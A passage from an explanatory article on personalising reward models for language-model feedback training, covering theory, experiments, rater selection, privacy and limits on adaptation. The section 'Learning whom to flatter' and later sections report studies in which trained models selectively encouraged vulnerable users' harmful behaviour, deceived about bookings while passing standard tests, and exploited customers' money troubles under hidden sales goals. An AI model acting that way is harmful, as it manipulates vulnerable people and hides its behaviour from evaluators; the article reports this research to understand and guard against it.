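Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking raters for their reasons and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons reflected the qualities they perceived in an answer more than its measurable features. This gives some grounds for caution about using reasons, whereas the pairs don't depend on raters' ability to explain themselves.

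### Why conditioning can hurt when people agree

A conditioned model has more to learn than a pooled one. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups prefer the detailed answer, and the developer asks 25 raters, five of whom belong to group B. The majority of all 25 will favour the wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 32% for the majority of the five. A model that treats group B separately discards 20 relevant opinions for no benefit, because the groups agree.

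Proposition 2 of Barreto and colleagues expresses this cost in general terms. With m raters who each judge n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, it states that

loss of the trained model ≤ loss of the best model + 2 × [(1 / 3m) × (g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))) + 2α], where g = ln(2K/δ)

Here α is a small tolerance. K is the number of representative reward models needed for every model the developer considers to have one whose loss is always within α of its own. W and B are the two variances from Proposition 1, computed for the model whose loss varies most.

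Any pooled model is a conditioned model whose output doesn't depend on the user. Allowing conditioning therefore can't raise the loss of the best model, but it generally raises K. If people agree, the best conditioned model is no better than the best pooled one, so the limit on the trained model's loss stays the same or rises. If people disagree, the best loss may fall by more than the rest of the formula rises, which would lower the limit.

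Suppose there are a million distinguishable pooled models, and conditioning lets the developer choose one of them independently for each group. With two groups, K rises from 10⁶ to 10¹². Take 10,000 raters who make one comparison each, count errors as the loss, assume the largest possible variance, and ignore α. At 95% confidence, the allowance for learning from a limited sample is 0.06 for a pooled model, 0.08 for two groups and 0.18 for ten. If the raters were a random sample of the users in the two-group example, conditioning would lower the best possible error rate from 46% to 30%, far more than the 0.02 it adds to the allowance. If the two groups agreed, conditioning would bring no gain to offset that 0.02. These allowances are upper limits, so a higher one shows only that a conditioned model may need more data for the same guarantee, not that it will do worse.

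Conditioning can also reduce the variance when groups disagree. If everyone gets the short answer, the error rate is 70% in group A and 30% in group B, so a developer who by chance recruits too many people from one group gets a misleading average. The correct conditioned model has an error rate of 30% in both groups, and its between-person variance is zero when members of a group share tastes. More comparisons from the same raters then keep improving the estimate of its loss, whereas differences between people usually limit that improvement.

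The proposition assumes that raters and users come from the same population, but it extends to populations that differ only in their mix of people. If the best model is the best one for every kind of person, the trained model's excess loss is at least zero for each kind. Its average among users is therefore at most the largest ratio q(h)/p(h) times its average among raters. That ratio is 3 in the two-group example and would be 60 if group B made up only 1% of the raters.

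Finer features make it more plausible that raters and users who share them want the same answers, but they also leave fewer raters of each kind and increase the number of possible models. In the most general case Barreto and colleagues consider, their limit on ln K grows in proportion to the number of different people. Treating each person separately would then require more feedback for every additional person, unless the reward model assumes that people's tastes have much in common.

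## How well do reward models that condition on the user work?

Practical designs assume that people's tastes overlap. They learn most of the model from everyone's comparisons and describe each person with a short list of numbers. The designs differ mainly in how a new user gets those numbers.

### An embedding for each rater

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapt Direct Preference Optimization to individual raters. They give each rater an embedding, a block of numbers that the language model processes before the prompt as if it were ten extra tokens (words or parts of words). Training adjusts these numbers to best fit the rater's comparisons.

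With many raters, the method can build each embedding as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones. For 1,500 people and ten shared embeddings, it then learns ten blocks of numbers plus ten weights per person, instead of 1,500 separate blocks. The training loss is

α × (loss using the rater's own embedding) + (1 − α) × (loss using a generic embedding)

where α sets the balance between the two. The second term uses the same comparisons but hides who made them, so the generic embedding learns what raters have in common.

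In one test, Li and colleagues simulated ten raters, seven who always preferred the longer of two summaries and three who always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary is optimal for someone who always prefers the shorter one, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The embedding had captured these three raters' preference for shorter summaries, but the comparisons didn't indicate a minimum length.

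Someone who was not a rater gets the generic embedding. In the two-group example, where group A supplies most of the raters and group B most of the users, a new user from group B would get the detailed answer that group A prefers. The method also accepts a written description of the user, which may help. Without one, it does not reduce the population gap for users who gave no feedback.

### Inferring a new user's tastes

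Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a new user's tastes from a few of their comparisons. As Barreto and colleagues describe it, an encoder network turns the comparisons into a latent variable, an unobserved numerical summary of the user's tastes, which the reward model takes as an input. The model needs no further training for a new user because the encoder has already learned to infer tastes from comparisons.

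Barreto and colleagues propose a simpler design, the reward-feature model. It scores an answer y to a prompt x for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and answer A scores 2 higher than answer B on detail and 1 lower on warmth. For someone who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.5, A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, so they choose A with probability 0.82. For someone who weights detail at −0.5 and warmth at 1, A's reward is 2 lower than B's, so they choose A with probability 0.12.

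Training and adaptation go as follows:

1. The developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer with d outputs, one for each feature.
2. Each rater gets their own d weights. The data must show which comparisons came from the same rater, but an anonymous number is enough.
3. For each comparison, the model predicts the rater's choice from the difference in features and that rater's weights. Training then adjusts both the weights and the network that computes the features.
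4. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the network, asks the user to compare some pairs of answers, and fits only the d new weights.

Nobody specifies the features, and raters never have to explain their choices. The last step is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable. The developer can then have a language model generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest personal reward.

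### The experiments with synthetic raters

Barreto and colleagues used synthetic people so that they could control how much the people disagreed. They defined 13 measurable qualities of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic person likes or dislikes each quality, which gives 8,192 possible people, and always chooses the answer with the higher total score based on those likes and dislikes. The researchers used about 61,000 prompts with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and built their reward models on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model. In the standard setup, the training data came from the choices of 60 synthetic people and the test data from those of another 500. Each person had a 70% chance of liking each quality.

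After ten comparisons from a new person, a model with 32 features predicted that person's other choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for a pooled reward model. Ten choices between two answers can't identify which of the 8,192 possible combinations of 13 tastes a person has, so much of the model's accuracy came from the shared features. Only about one test person in twenty would have had exactly the same combination as any of the raters.

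| Comparisons from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

The adapted model did worse than the pooled one when it had five comparisons or fewer. A product would therefore do better to start new users on the pooled model and switch later, or to start from average weights and adjust them gradually.

Barreto and colleagues also refitted the last layer of the trained pooled model for each person, which gave 62.9% accuracy, practically no gain. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ. That is plausible, since information about a quality that half the raters like and half dislike doesn't help a pooled model predict their choices. The test wasn't quite even, though, because the pooled model's last layer has 1,024 weights to fit from ten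 comparisons, while the reward-feature model has 32. Another design, which learns each person's weights together with several extra layers shared by all users, did worse still, at 55.4% or less.

Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, predicted choices no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons as examples in their prompts. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on a default standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs. In a follow-up, they defined a person who preferred whichever answer GPT-4 had scored as more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this person's choices without examples and 62.0% with them. Newer models may make better use of examples.

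The comparison with variational preference learning was nearly tied, 61.6% to 61.5%. That test used four synthetic raters, each judging by a single quality, and the same four appeared in training and testing. The test therefore doesn't measure how well variational preference learning adapts to new people.

These raters gave far more feedback than real ones do, and they never contradicted themselves. Each had supplied about 3,200 choices by the end of training, whereas the PRISM dataset has about 41 comparisons per participant. If people picked the answer they really preferred only 80% of the time, a model that predicted their true preference correctly 70.5% of the time would match just 62% of their recorded choices. The model would probably not reach 70.5% either, because the ten comparisons it adapts to would contain mistakes.

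A more realistic test used publicly available reward models, each trained on human preferences, in place of people. The researchers trained on all but one of these models and adapted to the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test was limited to prompts where personalisation could help most.

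### New people from the same population

In the main experiments, the raters and the test users came from the same distribution, so the results show only that the model can adapt to new people from the raters' population.

Another experiment did create a population gap. The test users liked each quality with a probability of 0.65, and the researchers varied the probability for the raters. The mismatch made both models less accurate, but the pooled model lost much more accuracy, especially as the raters' probability approached one half. At one half, the raters' likes and dislikes cancel out on average, so a pooled model has almost nothing to learn, while a model that distinguishes between raters can still learn what they disagree about.

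This supports the theoretical argument that conditioning makes the mix of people matter less. But the experiment was designed to meet the other conditions for success: raters and users with the same tastes made the same choices, both groups judged answers to the same kinds of prompts, and no user cared about a quality that the raters ignored. If no rater cares whether an answer works with a screen reader, the model is unlikely to learn a feature for it during training. A blind user could then supply hundreds of comparisons and still not get weights that describe what they want.

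### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues designed groupwise learning from human feedback for cases where a developer knows which groups a user belongs to but has no comparisons from that user. The method handles one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The groups may overlap, so it can't solve a separate problem for each one. For example, a woman over 65 belongs to both the women and the over-65s, but she can get only one answer.

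The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the answers for each group, and a weight that determines the group's influence. When a person arrives, it mixes the distributions of all the groups that person belongs to. The person then compares just one pair of answers, and the algorithm shifts those groups' distributions towards the preferred answer and gives more weight to groups whose distributions would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of all the mixtures used.

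Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no single lottery has a noticeable average advantage over this policy within any group. A group's distortion is the average utility of its best single lottery divided by the average utility it gets from the policy. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion then stays below the limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, which is about 5 when β is 10.

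User features can improve the worst case only if they are related to preferences. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, a policy that gives different groups different lotteries provides the same average utility as one lottery that mixes them, so it has the same worst case as a method that uses no information about the user. At the other extreme, if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, provided the model is allowed to move far enough to give that answer.

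The guarantee requires a lot of data. With four answers, six groups and 95% confidence, the formula requires about a million comparisons for a single prompt to guarantee that, for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, no lottery would beat the policy by more than 55% to 45%.

In practice the algorithm did well with much less. Brodkey and colleagues converted 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison per person. One group included everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion of whichever group fared worst.

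| | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Handing out the four coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Groupwise learning scored 1.08 (lower is better), which is much better than Nash learning (1.28) but only slightly better than no training (1.12). The researchers had looked at some of the data before choosing the groups, partly to find groups whose tastes differed from the average, so a developer who chose groups without looking at the data might gain less.

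The theory assumes that the people who supply the training comparisons come from the deployment population, and the coffee study tested its policies on people from the same survey. If the groups don't overlap and only their proportions change, each group's guarantee still holds, because it concerns an average within that group. The guarantee can fail when groups overlap. For example, if the users include more retired women than the raters did, the makeup of the group "women" has also changed.

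### PRISM participants, two years later

The best evidence from real people comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited participants in the PRISM dataset back after two years. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four versions of Llama models without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second was trained on all the PRISM feedback pooled, and the third on the same feedback with Li and colleagues' embeddings. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

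| | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pooled feedback. The embeddings added 1.5 points out of 100. The estimates imply that people choosing between the two trained models' first replies would pick the personalised model's about 53% of the time.

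Length explains part of the result. Both trained models wrote longer replies, and a reply's odds of being chosen rose 57% with every extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over the ordinary model, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage. So the embeddings probably captured something about individuals. Both trained models also became more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits.

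The small difference between personal and pooled training may arise because forty or so comparisons are too few to learn someone's tastes, or because people want much the same things in most conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the pooled model already personalises to some extent because people's prompts reveal what they like. If that is right, the pooled model would do worse with users who write prompts like the raters' but have different tastes.

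The study can't test how well the method works for new users, because every participant had supplied training data and had their own embedding. With hardly any population gap either, this is the easiest case for the method, and the gain was still small.

### Demographics, stated wishes and past choices

Age and gender are the easiest features to collect, but they are weak predictors of what one person will prefer. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would judge texts. Adding a person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the same person's earlier judgments improved them by a relatively large margin. Demographics also seem only weakly related to what people say they want. In one analysis of views on social order, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a clear difference between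 men and other participants, but none by education, marital status or English proficiency.

This is compatible with the differences between groups that other studies found. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer an answer, the difference is large enough to reverse the majority. Yet a model given only someone's age will predict their choice correctly just 55% of the time.

If a trait such as age only weakly predicts what people prefer, it matters less that the raters are younger than the users, but weighting or conditioning on age won't correct much either. The traits that do shape preferences may be ones that nobody has recorded. According to Fradkin and colleagues, when answers are equally accurate, people differ most in their taste for links, emoji and tables. They estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji, so a model will displease about half of users whether it includes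 emoji or leaves them out. They also estimate that only 9% prefer shorter answers, so a pooled model that favours longer ones suits most people.

Users' stated preferences can be very informative if they are specific enough. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the better answer in each pair is the one that meets a particular user's criteria. Reward models given no information about the user still reached up to 70–75% accuracy because personal criteria overlap with general qualities such as clear structure. A reward model can therefore score well above 50% on a personalisation benchmark without personalising anything. A model given the user's true criteria scored 98–99%, but this is an upper bound because no real user will supply a complete list of criteria for each question.

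General statements of preference may at least stay valid for a while. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Wu found that people tend to accept what they are shown as their own choice, so that figure may be too high.

Describing participants in the prompt did little to improve the models' ratings. The average rating was 52 when the prompt contained only demographics. It was 59 with a summary of the person's stated preferences and earlier conversations, roughly the same as for the ordinary model, while the model with personal embeddings got 65. Length again explains part of the difference, because the models with descriptions wrote the shortest replies. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small models and simple prompts, and that descriptions probably work better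 with the strongest models.

Past choices therefore look like the most useful feature, as long as they are explicit choices and not inferred from behavior. Kirk and colleagues checked whether the model a participant preferred was also the one they had written to first or written to most. It was in only 30–39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. A company that infers preferences from how much people type may get quite different results than if it asked them.

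People also care how a company gets information about them. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, participants gave an average of 74 to methods that ask for ratings or stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The more acceptable methods are also more informative, but they require effort from the user.

### Simulated raters

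Since real comparisons are expensive, many researchers have a language model play the user. Li and colleagues tested their embeddings on PRISM this way, with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o chose the personalised model's answers over those of an ordinarily trained model in 62–66% of 76 cases. Real participants later preferred the personalised model by only about 53% to 47%. The two tests differed in other ways (Li and colleagues, for example, counted ties as wins for both sides and gave both models a description of the user), but the simulated users made the method look much better than the real ones did.

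Kirk and colleagues compared simulated and real users by having GPT-4o repeat their experiment once for each participant, given that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its overall ranking of the four models matched the human one. It was much less reliable about individuals. Even when it read a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. Position also affected the simulated users far more than the real ones. The simulated users ranked the first model in the list best in 45% of cases and the last in 7%.

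The simulated users were also too much alike. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated messages varied far less than real ones, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. Simulated users tended to discuss remote work or universal basic income, while only real users brought up abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians.

Giving a simulated person a different background may change their ratings very little. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) assigned random demographic traits to simulated respondents. An age difference of about 16 years changed their ratings by at most 0.22 points on a scale that went up to 6, and usually by less than 0.10. Without individual data on the real respondents, it is impossible to tell whether age affected their ratings more.

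The ratings in the second column of the groupwise results came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing 16 different characters. If members of a simulated group agree more than real people would, the group is easier to satisfy, which affects the results in that column.

Simulation is also limited as a way to make up for a missing population. A developer whose raters include no one over 65 could use a language model to simulate older people's answers, but these would mostly repeat preferences the model learned from the developer's existing raters or from another company's.

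## Should the feedback match the users at all?

Reweighting and conditioning are both meant to make a reward model predict the choices of the users (population Q). This is the wrong goal when users prefer an answer that is bad for them or for someone else. Suppose that one of two answers to a medical question gave the wrong drug dose, and 70% of users preferred it because it sounded more confident. Raters who matched the users perfectly would teach the model to give the wrong dose.

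### What raters are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence, or exercise authority as members of a public. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which job they have in mind.

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, they should choose what the designers would have chosen. The developer recruits them for agreeing with its staff, tests them on examples the staff have labelled, and can overrule them at will. OpenAI's entry test for InstructGPT, which favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers, makes sense on this view. Coyne gives the example of style. Nobody can show that a chatbot ought to sound excited or neutral, and Coyne thinks a company is entitled to decide how its own product sounds. But if the company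 wants a style that users find readable, it needs raters who share the users' taste or can predict it, so differences between raters and users matter again.

When raters judge answers about medication doses, they supply evidence about a fact, so the developer should recruit people who know the subject, regardless of what share of users are patients. Agreement among qualified raters is a sign that they are right. Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether repeating an offensive word from a popular song is itself offensive. A representative sample of that community is then the natural choice, and the developer should keep the percentages instead of a majority verdict because it wants to know the spread of opinion.

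Raters' authority depends on who they are rather than what they know. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne argues that the choice of whether to state it affects the public enough to need democratic input. That requires randomly chosen raters who represent the population and a company that has agreed to follow their decision. If the company removed raters who disagreed with its staff, the decision would no longer be democratic.

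A single set of comparisons can't serve all of these purposes. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless without knowing whether to apply OpenAI's standard, their own or the community's. A company can also present its model as the public's choice even though its staff selected, coached and corrected the people who chose. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the company seems to share the blame for harm while keeping control. Coyne proposes collecting feedback on each quality separately, from raters suited to judging it. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne concedes that this raises the question of roles again.

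### When experts should replace users

Developers have good reason to hire experts, and so create a population gap on purpose, when users can't detect the quality that matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. The friend's replies more often endorsed the poster's account of events and of who was to blame, while the therapist's more often offered another way to see them. Lay raters found the versions about equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. More comparisons from lay raters would therefore teach a reward model little about this difference. The study did not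 follow the posters, so it remains unknown whether the endorsing replies harmed them.

Users may also notice agreement and reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly the answers in three preference datasets validated what the person had said. One dataset held Arena users' votes on answers to their own prompts. When someone made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Arena voters chose the more validating answer 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, whose creators sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values, raters chose the less validating answer 2 points more often. Across all claims, Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 9 points, which was often appropriate because the person was right. The contrast between the datasets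 suggests that people are poor judges of answers to their own disputes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who voted, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

Experts can disagree as well, and then the choice of expert settles a question of values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.4 is a common minimum acceptable score. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Interviews traced the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. An average of the three scores may describe an approach that none of them would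 take. Three people are too few to show how common each philosophy is, and even a larger panel couldn't show which one is right.

Experts did different tasks in the two mental health studies. Chi's clinically trained raters checked whether a reply contained a described behaviour, while the psychiatrists judged how safe and how good a reply was. Expertise helps people spot an endorsement, but it doesn't determine how directive a chatbot should be with someone in danger. A developer can check whether experts disagree on such questions by giving several of them the same answers and asking for their reasons. If they disagree about what matters, the developer must choose a policy and should say who chose it.

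### Users and everyone else

Even feedback that perfectly records what users want leaves out people who are affected by the model's output but never use it. Suppose landlords ask a chatbot for letters about late rent, and 90% of them prefer a threatening draft to a polite one. Each letter goes to two tenants, and only 10% of tenants would rather receive the threatening draft. Among everyone affected, support for the threatening draft is (0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 3, or 37%. Counting everyone equally is a moral choice, since landlords are entitled to send some letters that tenants dislike, but so is using only landlords' feedback, which gives tenants no weight.

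*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) calls people who don't interact with a system but are affected by it "indirect stakeholders". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes people directly involved in AI, including users, developers, companies and regulators, from the broader public that AI affects. The two groups overlap, but their interests can conflict, so alignment becomes a negotiation between them.

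It is much harder to say who belongs to that public than to count users. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, goes through the candidates after a workshop on public feedback for AI. The workshop was mainly about evaluating models, but anyone recruiting raters faces the same problem:

- Users leave records of real conversations, but these show little about why people asked or what happened afterwards. Dai calls ChatGPT users "a very particular choice" of public.
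- Participants in studies can answer detailed questions. Academic studies typically pay them up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop was unsure how this affects who takes part.
- Poll respondents can represent a whole country, though only coarsely. They are worth hearing because they differ from insiders: Americans in general are negative about AI, while experts and users of Anthropic's Claude are positive.
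- People who report problems on their own initiative can raise whatever concerns them, but they select themselves, like the users who click on thumbs.

Dai mainly argues that choosing which public to consult also determines which concerns count. National polls found new data centres about as unpopular as nuclear and coal power, or more so. Someone who objects to living beside a data centre may never use a chatbot, and they couldn't express that objection by comparing two answers.

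At present companies make this choice themselves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says that laboratories exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience, and calls for regulation and public participation. Panels chosen by lottery are one form of participation, but the organisers must first decide which population to draw from, because a panel that mirrors the population of the United States has no obvious authority over people in Brazil.

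### Learning whom to flatter

Conditioning on the kind of user favors whatever answer that kind rewards, even if it is encouragement to take drugs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn to do this. They trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. A few simulated users rewarded it for supporting the temptation, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model received background on each user that hinted at whether they were easily led. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage their harmful behavior while behaving properly with everyone else.

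A simplified calculation shows why information about the user matters so much. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of +1 from the vulnerable 2% and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouraging people earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. If it can, training teaches it to encourage only the vulnerable, which earns +1 each time. The reward model is then predicting users' approval correctly, and the harm comes from treating their immediate approval as the goal.

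Such behaviour is hard to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Tests on realistic users could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable user. Remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapist, even at three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in a separate booking task the model learned a different deception, talking users out of booking instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

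Raters and users are usually different people, which gives some protection. Williams and colleagues note that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later adapted three of these settings, made half the simulated users vulnerable, and trained 11 models with a different algorithm. Selective exploitation appeared again, but not in every model. Larger models tended to exploit vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81) and when discussing politics (+0.72).

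Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to the cues in each setting. The therapy prompts cast the model as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable. In the other settings, the model had to infer this from how the user wrote. When they added a therapist role and explicit warnings to the advice setting and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy. Larger models seem better both at following explicit warnings and at exploiting subtle signs of what a person wants to hear.

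Both studies simulated their users and used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so neither shows how often this happens in current products. Some evidence that clicks reward flattery does come from real use, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in production, reports that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common. The chatbots' developers judged models that predict these clicks unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

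### Election questions with memory on and off

Adaptation can also change what people learn about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) audited this in the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers were personalised.

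ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, so the researchers compared the effect of memory with that variation. An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

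These effects are small, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. They did not measure whether the slant changed anyone's beliefs or vote. But the audit may understate the total effect of personalisation, because turning memory off doesn't make the user anonymous. The model can often still see a full name, a rough location and data about past use.

Chatbots can adapt to users' politics even when users don't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their answers to AI-driven personas that discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming an ideology. An earlier MIT study, reported by Fortune (2025), found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" also swayed models' answers about the 2024 election. Cen, one of its researchers, suggested that developers avoid personalised responses to such questions and encourage more back-and-forth.

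If Democrats and Republicans each prefer answers that lean their way, a reward model conditioned on party will predict their choices better than a pooled one. Slanting answers toward each user's party is then an improvement, judged by how well the model matches users. Someone who thinks voters should all get the same account of the candidates has to reject that measure for these questions.

### Sensitive features

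Post-stratification intrudes little on privacy, because a company can ask raters for consent when it recruits them and can survey just a sample of users. Conditioning intrudes more, because it requires information about every user the model adapts to.

People's ordinary choices can reveal their religion, health or politics even if nobody asks about them. Suppose supporters of one party choose a certain kind of answer 60% of the time and supporters of another choose it 40% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence of which party someone supports. But if the parties have equal support and someone chooses that kind of answer in eight of ten independent comparisons, the odds that they support the first party are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues needs no demographic data, but the weights it fits to a person could encode their politics in the same way.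 According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory also draws on past conversations when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything.

A company that deploys someone else's model can have it use what customers reveal against them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden sales goals. In one example, a customer who was short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher. Twelve of the models used distress or money trouble in this way, though OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the hidden goals. The experiment involved no training on user feedback, so better raters alone would not remove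 the risk.

A developer who collects no personal details about users can't check whether the model works badly for those who are old, disabled or poor. Asking volunteers for these details and testing how well the model works for them would reveal some failures without profiling every user.

### Limits on adaptation

Defenders of personalisation can accept these objections and still let the model adapt to users within limits. One option is to let the model choose among answers by the user's taste only after every answer has passed a check that ignores who the user is. Different raters can set different parts of the check. For example, pharmacists can set the part on doses, and a representative panel can set the part on political questions. Williams and colleagues tried filters of this kind, but subtler manipulation got past them, so developers also need to test the model by sending the same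 prompt with different user profiles and comparing the answers.

A model can apply the same limits to everyone and still give different people different answers. Advice about drinking that suits most adults could endanger someone recovering from alcoholism. Information that makes a person easy to exploit can also help a model protect them. In experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, larger models were more careful when the prompt explicitly stated the person's vulnerability.

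Users could also see and change what the model has recorded about them, so that they could correct a wrong guess about their politics or delete a diagnosis they mentioned once. This addresses much of the privacy objection, provided that turning a feature off really removes it. It does less to prevent flattery, because people may be content with a profile that brings them agreeable answers, and even an accurate profile can increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a correct description of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while a description of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

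A more direct limit is to adapt style but not facts. A model could tell a nurse and a patient the same dose but explain it differently. *PersistBench* (2026) makes part of this testable by identifying questions whose answers should be neutral and factual whatever the user believes. Current systems don't reliably keep style and facts separate. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a false memory from the user before a factual question raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers from 24% to 52%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract memories from past chats made models more sycophantic than supplying the chat history itself did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction.

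A reward model can build in this limit by adding two scores:

reward for user h = accuracy score + style score for h

If the style score always lies between −S and S, two answers' style scores can differ by at most 2S. An answer whose factual error lowers its accuracy score by more than 2S then ranks below a correct answer for every user, however much the user likes its style. This holds only if the accuracy score detects the error, so the raters behind that score should know the subject.

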